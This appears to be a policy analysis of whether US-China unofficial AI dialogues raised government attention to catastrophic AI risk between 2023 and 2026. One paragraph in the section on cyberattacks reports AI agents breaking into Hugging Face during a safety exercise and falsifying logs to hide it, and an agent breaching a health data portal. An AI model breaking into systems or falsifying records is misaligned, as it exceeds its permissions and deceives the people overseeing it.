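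David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, said on the Brookings podcast that Track 2 participants can never claim more access than those in official talks, but he hopes they can contribute better ideas.

### Brookings and Tsinghua

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS grew out of a session on AI that CISS held at its World Peace Forum in July 2019. Brookings then proposed bilateral talks to Fu Ying, who chaired the centre, and the first round took place that October. There had been 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Two philanthropic organisations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have funded the work.

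Meserole and his colleagues worried about an arms race, and the two governments had very few ways to discuss AI. The group hoped the two leading powers could work out norms that other countries would later adopt, as it thought had happened with nuclear weapons.

The American team has good connections. Colin Kahl, who was leading it by 2025, had been undersecretary of defense for policy under President Biden. On the Chinese side, CISS draws on nearly 30 experts, though not all attend every round. The teams have discussed how military AI identifies targets, what data it learns from and how it can comply with international law.

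They have also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, wrote scenarios in which a reader couldn't tell whose AI had malfunctioned. When participants met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. Lu Chuanying, one of the Chinese experts, remembered that nobody wanted events to get out of control and almost everyone stressed the need to keep humans in charge. The games clearly gave participants a vivid idea of how a military accident could escalate, but it is harder to say whether any official got the same idea from them.

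The participants have disagreed about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human thinking across a wide range of tasks. Ryan Hass, who moderated the 2025 discussion, had found his Chinese colleagues more sceptical about when, or whether, AGI would arrive. Lu doubted that existing methods would lead to it. Xiao Qian of CISS replied that Chinese experts argued fiercely about this.

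This matters because participants pass on their own opinions when they brief officials at home. An official briefed by Lu in 2025 would probably have heard a strong warning about AI on the battlefield and a much weaker one about machines that escape human control. In his June 2026 chapter for Xiao and colleagues, Lu called AGI an issue of "paramount strategic importance". The dialogue may have contributed to his interest, but AI had also improved a great deal by then.

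Hass says progress over the years has been "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and others that were suddenly productive. A funder could easily misjudge the dialogue after one unproductive meeting.

### INHR and the Chinese arms control association

INHR, a non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) run a dialogue with a similar military focus. Founders Pledge paid €115,000 towards a session on AI and biological risks, and says the dialogue is the one DefenseScoop covered in Thailand.

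AI came up around 2018, when one of the experts suggested it for an existing series of talks. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) soon wrote about it in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019). CACDA is also linked to official disarmament work through its secretary-general, Dai Huaicheng, who is a trustee of the UN's disarmament research institute, according to UNIDIR (2026).

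Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined the American side in about 2020, just after retiring as an Air Force general. At the time, the experts were working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Shanahan recalls that the two sides talked past each other until they put their definitions in writing.

In one exercise, an AI-enabled weapon belonging to a fictional country hit another country's plane and killed the pilot. The algorithm had made a mistake, but participants realised that nobody would believe this during a crisis. General principles about responsible AI would not help. The country would need records of how it had tested the weapon and an investigation process that its rival could trust.

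The former official who described the exercise called it "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had arrived wanting to discuss principles. This is an American's impression of what the Chinese learned, but it fits the later agenda, when the experts moved on to standards for testing military AI, including investigations after accidents. CNAS (2024) describes a paper on testing that American, Chinese and other experts developed over nearly two years of Track 2 discussion. The paper probably came from the same dialogue, given its subject and date.

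Some exchanges went badly. During a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75 per cent, then asked whether an accident would mean one dead American. The former official who described this to DefenseScoop thought the Chinese official might have been joking. If a serving official took part, the session was closer to Track 1.5 than its label suggests.

The same DefenseScoop article contains one of the boldest claims that any dialogue has raised government attention to AI. An anonymous participant in the Thailand meeting said that without Track 2 dialogues, AI probably wouldn't have been among the seven results of Biden and Xi's November 2023 summit. The participant argued that the subject was so complicated that officials had to become comfortable with it before they could recommend it to their leaders.

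This is a plausible account of how officials prepare a summit. Officials may have needed a private dialogue to find out whether the other side would agree to discuss AI, but they didn't need one to notice it. By late 2023 ChatGPT had been famous for a year, and both governments had just attended Britain's summit on AI safety.

Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* gives the Brookings dialogue some credit for preparing the official talks in Geneva in May 2024. Any such preparation had limits. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The discussion drifted into politics and trade. The Brookings dialogue had been running for almost five years, so its participants might have been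 expected to warn both governments about the mismatch.

### The war scare of 2020

Journalists and official documents confirm much of the story that a former Pentagon policymaker told Founders Pledge about Chinese fears of an American attack. In Axios' *Mark Milley's crisis*, sources say Chinese leaders were receiving bad intelligence. Defense Secretary Mark Esper worried that the misunderstanding could start a conflict, and had his policy office send a reassuring message through a backchannel.

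General Milley called his Chinese counterpart on 30 October. A former official told Good Morning America that the call was part of an effort Esper had begun a week earlier. According to Mediaite's *Pentagon Report Says China Feared U.S. Would Start War*, China's defence ministry confirmed Esper's reassurance, and the Pentagon later confirmed the episode in a report to Congress.

The evidence that unofficial dialogues played a role still comes from the one anonymous policymaker. Good Morning America and the South China Morning Post connect the American calls to intelligence about Chinese fears. Both explanations could be true, because an intelligence report may include what a Chinese scholar told an American at a dialogue. But if American agencies had also learned of the fears in other ways, Esper would probably have acted without the dialogues.

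The alarm doesn't seem to have spread far. The Washington Times (2021) found that only Pentagon officials knew of the scare. A former White House official said that senior people there, including the national security adviser, had seen no such intelligence. They may not have been told, or the Pentagon may have exaggerated the danger.

If the policymaker is right, the dialogues did raise attention, because American defence leaders learned about a fear they hadn't known they were causing. This makes 2020 the one of the three cases that best supports the theory, although the Chinese government wanted Washington to hear the message.

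### Military talks after 2022

Sarah Beran describes how the US government used unofficial dialogues for its own purposes. China cut off direct military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Beran's colleagues on the National Security Council used Track 2 dialogues to float ideas about what renewed talks could cover and how senior the participants should be. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks.

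Beran saw directly what the government did with the results, so she is a better witness than most dialogue participants. She also now has a stake in the subject, as the incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several Track 2 dialogues. The agreement to resume talks is public, but KPBS quotes no other official on the part the dialogues played.

If Beran is right, information from a Track 2 meeting can reach people who advise the president, at least when they have asked for it. But the dialogue did not alert the White House to the problem. Officials already knew that the Chinese military had stopped answering, were attending to the problem, and supplied the ideas themselves. An organiser with an unwelcome warning about AI might have a harder time.

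### Human control of nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the case most relevant to catastrophic AI risk, because an AI system that launched nuclear weapons by mistake could cause a catastrophe. Shanahan told KPBS that the understanding was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level".

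Kahl made a weaker claim at the Brookings event two months after Lima. He said the experts had agreed on the principle and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it. He and Shanahan both took part in unofficial dialogues, so neither is an impartial witness.

In April 2024 Hass and Kahl wrote in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that the two teams shared an understanding on human control of nuclear weapons. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* also suggested the principle as an early success for official talks. Both were published before the presidents spoke, so the experts didn't invent the connection afterwards.

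The idea wasn't new, though. The United States had pledged in 2022 to keep a human involved in any use of nuclear weapons. In *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024), Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI, cited this pledge and called human control "a low bar to clear", but noted that China's military had made no similar pledge. So if the dialogues changed a government's policy, it was probably China's.

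MacCarthy and Schonander doubt that either government had to be persuaded. They think both already considered human control sensible and negotiated only when and how to announce it. Xi is unlikely to have needed foreign experts to tell him that a computer shouldn't be able to start a nuclear war without his approval.

A dialogue could still have helped Xi and Biden state the principle together. If Kahl's team reported that well-connected Chinese experts accepted it, American officials could propose it without much fear of a refusal. That would save diplomats time and embarrassment, but it is different from alerting them to a danger. To show that the dialogue influenced Xi's decision, a historian would need a Chinese document or official linking the experts' agreement to it.

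Shanahan's word "only" is therefore too strong. The dialogues plausibly made the announcement easier, and may have made it happen sooner. But the American pledge came two years before the announcement, so the dialogues can't have first drawn Washington's attention to the problem.

### Kissinger's last visit to Xi

Sometimes one person has enough access to make a dialogue unnecessary. Henry Kissinger, who had learned of Soviet fears about China through early contacts with Pugwash, visited Beijing in July 2023, aged 100. He met Xi and the defence minister, Li Shangfu, who had recently refused to meet his American counterpart. A White House spokesman complained that a private citizen could talk to the minister when the US government couldn't. The visit was evidently an exception to Edelman's rule that outsiders never have better access than officials.

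*The Economist* reported a year later that Kissinger had warned Xi about the catastrophic risks of AI. In October 2023 Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. They wanted Biden and Xi to discuss the dangers of AI in person and to set up an advisory group of scientists from both countries. A month later, the two presidents agreed to official talks on AI.

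The order of events suggests that Kissinger may have influenced Xi. Given Kissinger's reputation in China, a warning from him would have been hard to dismiss as an American trick. But Xi was already giving the subject some attention. In May 2023 he had chaired a meeting of the party's National Security Commission that called for better governance of AI security. Kissinger may have made the danger seem larger or more urgent to him. Dialogue participants, Kissinger and the organisers of Britain's summit could all claim some credit for the November agreement, since the timing is consistent with each having contributed.

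Access to top leaders is especially valuable in China, where a remark from Xi can make a subject safe for many lower officials to work on. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told China Daily (*Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026) that even limited official talks matter because they show a "green light from the top".

Kissinger's own interest in AI also supports the case for unofficial meetings. In a 2018 essay for *The Atlantic*, he described nearly skipping the session on AI at a conference on transatlantic relations. He stayed, became fascinated and later wrote a book on the subject with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. His meeting with Xi came about eight years after that session. No organiser could have planned this, and few would have tracked the session's effects for long enough to notice it.

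This kind of access is also easily lost. Li lost his job as defence minister in October 2023, and Kissinger died the following month. *The Economist* reported that American executives and former officials had continued to meet Chinese counterparts in what participants called the Kissinger Dialogues, but they don't have his fifty years of acquaintance with Chinese leaders.

### A senator who invited the scholars

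In Washington, a politician can organise the meeting himself. On 30 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public event on Capitol Hill about existential risks from AI. Two speakers came from China: Xue Lan, head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, and Yi Zeng, head of the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance. The others were Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT and founder of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal.

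According to *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), published by Xue's institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG, the four scholars agreed that AI could plausibly become uncontrollable and that governments weren't doing enough about it. Xue proposed "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers could work together on safety technology and monitor shared risks. Sanders said that citizens of both countries expected their governments to cooperate.

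Sanders must have cared about the problem before he sent the invitations, so the event can't explain his interest. The event fits Hall and Deardorff's theory that outside experts mainly help politicians who already agree with them. The scholars gave him expert support and a striking picture of Chinese and American scientists on the same side, which he could use with colleagues and voters.

To raise government attention, the event had to influence other politicians, and there is little evidence that it did. In its account, the institute names no other legislator who attended. Sanders is well known, but he is one of a hundred senators and often holds minority positions. A dialogue participant hoping to reach Congress would probably also want a Republican host.

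### What studies of access have measured

Social scientists in other fields have measured some of the steps that dialogue organisers can only describe. *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort and colleagues, covered 2,150 Brazilian municipalities across two experiments. In addition to the experiment on reminder letters for taxpayers, the researchers offered mayors and other local officials the results of policy evaluations. The officials were willing to give something up to see the findings, changed their beliefs when they learned them, and valued large studies more than small ones.

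This suggests that officials want good evidence and can use it, which is encouraging for anyone who briefs them. But the studies answered questions that the mayors already had, such as whether a programme worked, and someone briefing a minister on loss of control has no large trial to cite. Even with a policy as simple as the reminder letters, briefing 100 mayors would lead only about ten more to adopt it, and few briefings on international AI policy are likely to do as well.

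A briefing is possible only if an official agrees to meet. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016) describes an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The organisation told some offices, chosen at random, that these members were donors, and told the others only that they were local constituents.

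The member of Congress or chief of staff met the visitors in 2.4 per cent of cases when the office thought they were ordinary constituents, and in 12.5 per cent when it knew they were donors. Very few such meetings took place in either group, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the researchers found a similar pattern for other senior staff.

The result supports Ruhl's emphasis on convening power. The same request can reach a chief of staff or a junior assistant depending on who seems to be making it. But donors offer politicians money, while a retired general or a computer scientist offers information and perhaps prestige, so the result may not apply to them. The experiment also measured only who attended the meetings, and a senior official can attend one without giving the subject any further attention.

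Personal ties seem to have a value of their own. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator brought in 24 per cent less revenue, on average, after that senator left office. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been more powerful.

The lobbyists would not have lost their knowledge of policy when their old boss left, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. Revenue is only a rough measure of influence, though, because clients can overestimate what a connection will do for them. The lobbyists also kept about three-quarters of their revenue, which suggests that their expertise and other contacts were worth more than that one tie.

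Kahl could call many former colleagues at the Pentagon while Biden was president, but the political appointees among them left in January 2025. Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration was less engaged with Track 2 than earlier administrations. Founders Pledge recommends that organisers recruit people from both American parties, which should keep a dialogue from losing most of its contacts in one election.

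### Candour or evidence

Edelman thinks an advantage of Track 2 is that governments have "total deniability". They can adopt or drop an idea without admitting where they found it. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams worked for a few years before publishing anything about their dialogue, and Meserole believes the privacy helped them build trust.

This makes success very hard to prove. An official who adopts an idea from a dialogue has no reason to say so, and the organisers may have promised not to disclose it. Donors have to rely on the organisers' own account or on anonymous stories like the one about 2020.

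Publishing more would have drawbacks too. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian writes that researchers need to know that taking part won't harm their companies or make future travel harder. A Chinese engineer who admits to a weakness in his employer's model could get in trouble if the remark were published with his name.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations runs a partly open dialogue, a compromise that lets outsiders check who met and what they agreed on, but not whom the delegates briefed afterwards.

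Organisers could also keep dated private records, such as memos and a list of briefings, and show them to an independent evaluator a few years later. The article that Hass and Kahl published seven months before the Lima meeting similarly established what the experts had agreed on and when. Better still, the evaluator could ask the officials who were briefed what they already knew about the risk and what they did afterwards.

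## Has official attention risen, and did the dialogues cause it?

Without interviews of that kind, an outsider has to rely on governments' public actions. Chinese leaders have given catastrophic AI risk fairly steady attention since 2023. American attention rose that year, fell sharply in 2025 and recovered in 2026. Unofficial dialogues between the two countries continued throughout, so the dialogues alone can't explain the American reversals.

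### From Bletchley to Geneva

Chinese officials spoke publicly about loss of control before the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to stop it at critical moments. Yi Zeng, who later signed the first IDAIS statement, warned the council that AI could cause human extinction. Both remarks appear in a list MIRI published in July 2026.

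Three months later the Chinese foreign ministry published its Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported talks on an international institution to govern AI. Based on dates from MIRI and ITU, it came out on the last day of the first IDAIS meeting.

Speeches and documents like these are step 3 on the five-step scale of attention. Both governments reached step 4, a place on the agenda of leaders or official talks, in November 2023. At Britain's Bletchley Park summit, they and more than two dozen other countries declared that many AI risks are international and need international cooperation. Two weeks later, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed to hold official talks on AI.

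Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024, between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign-policy officials, few of whom could probably have discussed how models fail. The mismatch suggests that both governments had put AI on the agenda without agreeing on which AI problem to discuss. They held no second round before Biden left office, although he and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons.

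### Washington loses interest

The AI summit in Paris in February 2025 showed how quickly attention can fade. Whittlestone notes in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that the British "AI Safety Summit" had become the "AI Action Summit". The American vice president, JD Vance, told the audience that he wasn't there to talk about AI safety.

Whittlestone, an adviser at the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, suggests several possible reasons, including changes of government, more urgent priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI. These reasons do not include a shortage of dialogues, and the IDAIS scientists had met in Venice five months earlier, while the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua was in its sixth year.

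Some American officials kept working on the subject even while the country's leaders showed little interest. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests advanced models, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024. In May 2026 it announced similar ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Brookings. So the United States stayed at step 2, with staff assigned to the problem.

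Chinese leaders kept talking about the risks. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in Davos that reckless competition between countries could lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. China's AI safety association, its counterpart to foreign safety institutes, launched in February.

MIRI's list can make Chinese attention to AI risk look greater than it was. MIRI compiled it to show that China wants to cooperate, so it had no reason to include speeches about growth. Brookings' description of the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai gives a better sense of proportion. At the conference, Xi called for measures against loss of control, but officials had also announced over 140 forums and more than 300 product launches. Security governance was one of eight areas of AI cooperation in an action plan released there.

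### Washington comes back

American leaders became interested again in 2026. In April Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities, and in May Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new round of official AI talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that high-level concern about AI risks had grown in both countries since Mythos was released.

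In June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It sets up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", and a scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release. This comes close to step 5, where money or rules follow, but the scheme is voluntary. Brookings also points out that the order doesn't explain what officials should look for during the 30 days, beyond whether a model is covered.

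The administration was more willing to discuss AI risks with Beijing than with a larger group. In July, the United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office to a dialogue on AI governance in Geneva that was open to all 193 UN member states. The adviser talked mainly about economic growth and AI adoption.

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during trade talks led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence, after several about trade. China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

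Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. American officials had already announced plans for an incident line, but *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that Friday, the White House published a fact sheet describing further plans. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, on risks and benefits, meet again by November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

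Both governments seemed to want the arrangement. Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported four days later that China would continue the official exchanges. But the governments hadn't decided what counted as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the U.S. government's international broadcaster, that each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they told each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. The promised channel, at step 4, therefore depended on work at steps 2 and 5.

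Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He expected the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is good evidence that the official agenda had begun to include problems that AI safety scientists worry about. AI was still one subject among many. The rest of the speech covered tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of soybeans and coal, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

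### What happened in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He also gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should start without a human (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

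The difference could be very large in practice, because under the narrower version a general could approve an operation and leave AI to choose hundreds of targets within it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article, notes that American officials haven't explained whether a commander would have to confirm each attack or only approve the operation.

According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that "AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account didn't mention limits on military systems either. The Shenzhen talks therefore show that AI risk was on both presidents' agenda, but not that they agreed on a rule.

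It is unclear whether the governments held the round of talks they had promised for November. Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a Russian state news report, took Bessent's speech to mean that the round had started. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from a Taiwanese news site, took it to mean that preparations had started, and gave 27 November as the date of the talks without naming a source. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the talks as due that month. Officials may have counted their conversations in Shenzhen as the round, since VOA had reported that the round would probably take place around or during the summit there.

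Even without that round, leaders in both countries had clearly paid more attention to AI risk in 2026 than the American government had the year before. The September agreement and the Shenzhen meeting put both countries at step 4. Neither had fully reached step 5, though China was also considering its own rules. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that Beijing had proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data.

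### What would show that a dialogue was the cause?

Process tracing is a way to test a causal claim by looking for evidence of each step between the supposed cause and its effect. Some of that evidence must exist if the claim is true. For example, if a dialogue persuaded a government to act, some participant must have reached the officials who made the decision, directly or through other people. Political scientists call checking for such necessary evidence a "hoop test". Failing the test rules the claim out, but passing proves little, since participants talk to many officials who then do nothing.

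Other evidence, known as "smoking gun" evidence, would be very surprising if the claim were false. One example would be an internal memo that proposed an incident channel and credited a Track 2 meeting. Finding such evidence would nearly settle the question, but failing to find it would be much weaker evidence against the claim, because officials often act without recording where they got an idea.

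A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a dialogue caused a government to act, then looks for each kind of evidence separately.

| Evidence | Chance of it existing if the dialogue was the cause | Chance if it was not | Belief if the evidence exists | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A participant reached the officials who acted | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
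| An official memo credits the dialogue | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |

The memo's absence lowers the analyst's belief by only four percentage points. The drop should be even smaller for private dialogues, because they offer governments deniability. Most of what follows therefore relies on the weaker tests.

### Timing and access

IDAIS can't have started official interest in catastrophic AI risk in 2023, because its scientists first met in October. Britain had announced its summit in June, and Zhang had warned the Security Council in July. The timing doesn't rule out dialogues on military AI as a cause, because some had been running since about 2018.

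Every major dialogue passes the test for 2026, but this is not very informative because the same dialogues were also running in early 2025, when American leaders stopped paying attention. The dialogues may have prevented a steeper fall, but there is no way to observe that. If meetings were the main influence on Washington, attention should have fallen less than it did.

It is harder to show that the dialogues reached American decision-makers. Berkowitz reports that in the talks before the September summit, Bessent focused on creating the incident channel. To cause the American decision, a dialogue would probably have had to reach Bessent, his staff or Trump. The best-connected American participants had mostly served under Biden, often in the Pentagon, and their ties would have been less useful at Trump's Treasury.

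Bessent did have contact with one organiser of Track 2 dialogues, the National Committee, which hosted his November speech at its annual gala. But he gave the speech about seven weeks after he had pushed for the channel, and it doesn't show what anyone in the audience told him. A private briefing from the committee before he pushed for the channel would be much better evidence of influence.

Chinese participants seem to have had better access. Andrew Yao, Yi Zeng and Xue Lan are all leaders of the AI safety association, so a Chinese official who wants advice on loss of control could easily end up talking to one of them. Yao and Zeng have also taken part in IDAIS. The public record doesn't connect any of the three to He Lifeng, who led the September talks, or to Xi's decision to hold them.

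ITU says consensus statements have informed official negotiations, while participants told KPBS that the Trump administration engages less with Track 2 than its predecessors did. Both could be right, because they concern different periods. ITU published its report in 2025. By then, the only talks on AI between the US and Chinese governments had been the Geneva talks and the exchanges that led to the nuclear understanding. ITU's claim may also cover multilateral meetings such as Bletchley, but it can't cover anything that happened in 2026.

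### Credit and wording

Officials have not publicly credited the dialogues with the 2026 agreements. According to Sputnik, Bessent said the American side had begun the new round on Trump's instructions. The Chinese commerce ministry described the trade consultations as guided by the consensus between the two presidents. Officials in both countries routinely credit their leaders, so these statements are little evidence that the dialogues had no effect.

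The content of the agreements should be a better guide to the dialogues' influence, since negotiators who borrow an idea may keep its details. In 2024, scientists in Venice had proposed that national authorities report AI incidents to each other. Tsinghua experts had worried that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for an attack, and Bessent wanted the talks to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

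Both similarities are too general to show borrowing. Berkowitz notes that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", so a negotiator who knew that history could have thought of it. Brookings reports that incident sharing was a main subject of AI discussions at the G7 summit in France in June 2026. That was three months before the agreement with China, so American officials could have brought the idea from there.

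A better test may eventually be possible if the governments define which incidents they must report, because researchers could compare that definition with earlier Track 2 papers. Outside experts have already suggested different definitions. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the channel would probably cover events that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo proposed a lower threshold, which would include an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. If an official text used an unusual threshold found in one dialogue's paper, that would be nearly conclusive evidence that the dialogue influenced it.

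The military understanding from Shenzhen is slightly better evidence that the dialogues had an effect, because participants in the Brookings and Tsinghua war games had stressed human control for years. But the two governments had already accepted that principle for nuclear weapons in 2024, so officials who wanted something to announce in Shenzhen could have just extended it.

### Cyberattacks and runaway agents

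AI's new cyberattack abilities are a simpler explanation for Washington's return to the subject than the dialogues are. Mythos came out in April, and the presidents agreed to talks in May. The June executive order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and gave it a leading role in the 30-day access scheme, alongside two security agencies. In September the Treasury secretary pushed for an incident channel with China. Each step follows easily from the one before without a Track 2 meeting.

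This explanation should be tested in the same way as the claim that the dialogues raised concern. Chow connects the growth in concern to Mythos but quotes no official who says that the model changed their mind. Bessent, the American official most involved in the talks, comes closest to saying so. In his CNBC interview after Shenzhen, he called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and argued that America's lead in AI was the best defence. His words suggest that he was thinking at least as much about China as about AI escaping human control.

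In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These incidents can't have caused the May agreement, which came first. They could explain why, by September, the two governments had added a way to warn each other. Triolo used this kind of break-in as his example of when they might need it.

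After the Paris summit, Whittlestone had similarly suggested that a striking new capability or a prominent AI failure could revive political interest, and she advised people working on AI safety to prepare proposals for that moment. The same advice follows from Kingdon's theory of policy windows. If both are right, the dialogues' influence in 2026 would come mostly from proposals they had already produced.

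Once officials were interested, many other people also offered proposals, so the participants in any single dialogue would have had to compete to get theirs adopted. China Daily reported that experts met at Brookings in October to suggest practical steps for the official talks. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

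### Company leaders and official advisers

AI company executives can reach governments without a Track 2 dialogue. In June 2026 France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to a working lunch with the G7 leaders, where they discussed regulation. Few Track 2 participants could expect to discuss AI with several heads of government at once.

Company leaders and employees who ask for a slowdown also have some credibility that outside scientists may lack, because they know the newest models and could lose money if their company slows down. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay about the danger of losing control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted it and called for a pause in advanced AI development.

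Wang's essay came out three days after the Shenzhen meeting, so it can't have influenced what Trump and Xi agreed there. Ansari also seems to have been convinced already, since she asked how many more warnings lawmakers would need. But there is a public record of a warning and a politician's response to it, which is rare with private briefings.

Governments have also built their own sources of advice. Yoshua Bengio, who convenes IDAIS, also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. The panel presented its first report to member states in July 2026. People at a Brookings meeting that month thought governments' views of AI risks were converging, partly because of this report and the International AI Safety Report. A diplomat who repeats one of Bengio's warnings is now more likely to have got it from an official report than from a dialogue's statement.

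Domestic advice may explain more in Beijing, where scientists such as Yao and Zeng can talk to officials whether or not they have been abroad. Zeng held strong views about extinction before he attended IDAIS. Meetings with foreign scientists may still have given him new arguments or made his warnings more credible at home, much as American physicists helped their Soviet colleagues on missile defence. But AI has no equivalent yet of the letter in which Soviet scientists credited the Americans.

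### Trade, chips and the need for something to announce

Trump and Xi planned four meetings in 2026, in Beijing, Washington, Shenzhen and Miami. Officials needed results from each one, and an AI dialogue was relatively easy to agree to because neither side had to give up tariffs, chips or territory. Trump could agree to talk about AI incidents while still opposing what he called "any form of globalist regulation".

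The governments discussed AI within their trade consultations, which supports this explanation. UDN reported that preparations for the November round continued under the same arrangement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Under this explanation, AI risk reached the agenda because the presidents were meeting so often, even if neither was especially worried about it.

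Governments can also want AI talks in order to learn about a rival. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argued at an Asia Society event in July 2026 that the talks would help the United States see where China was going and what its vulnerabilities were. An official who agreed with her could support the dialogue while caring little about catastrophic risk.

The chip dispute makes it less likely that China was simply trading cooperation on AI risk for chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American commerce department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. On the day of the meeting, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said Beijing firmly opposed recent American trade restrictions, according to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication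 at all levels*. The presidents still discussed AI risk, so the Chinese government was evidently not offering its cooperation in exchange for chips alone.

It is unclear whether officials met on 27 November, 11 days after the new restrictions, or China cancelled the meeting in protest. If they met, both governments probably saw some value in the AI talks themselves, whereas a cancellation would mean the talks were probably more of a bargaining chip.

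Trade bargaining explains the timing of the announcement better than its subject. The presidents could just as easily have announced cooperation on AI in medicine or farming. They chose incidents and human control, so something must have made those dangers seem worth discussing. Cyberattacks and escaped agents were probably the main reason in Washington, but they explain Beijing's interest less well, so scientists are more likely to have had an influence there.

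### A verdict for each government

| Government and period | Did dialogues cause the attention? | Did they supply ideas once officials were interested? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2023–24 | Unlikely | Plausibly, on human control of nuclear weapons |
| Washington, 2025 | No rise to explain | Little sign of it |
| Washington, 2026 | Very unlikely to be a main cause | Possibly, but the ideas had other obvious sources |
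| Beijing, 2023–24 | Unlikely at first, possibly a small part later | Plausibly, on human control of nuclear weapons |
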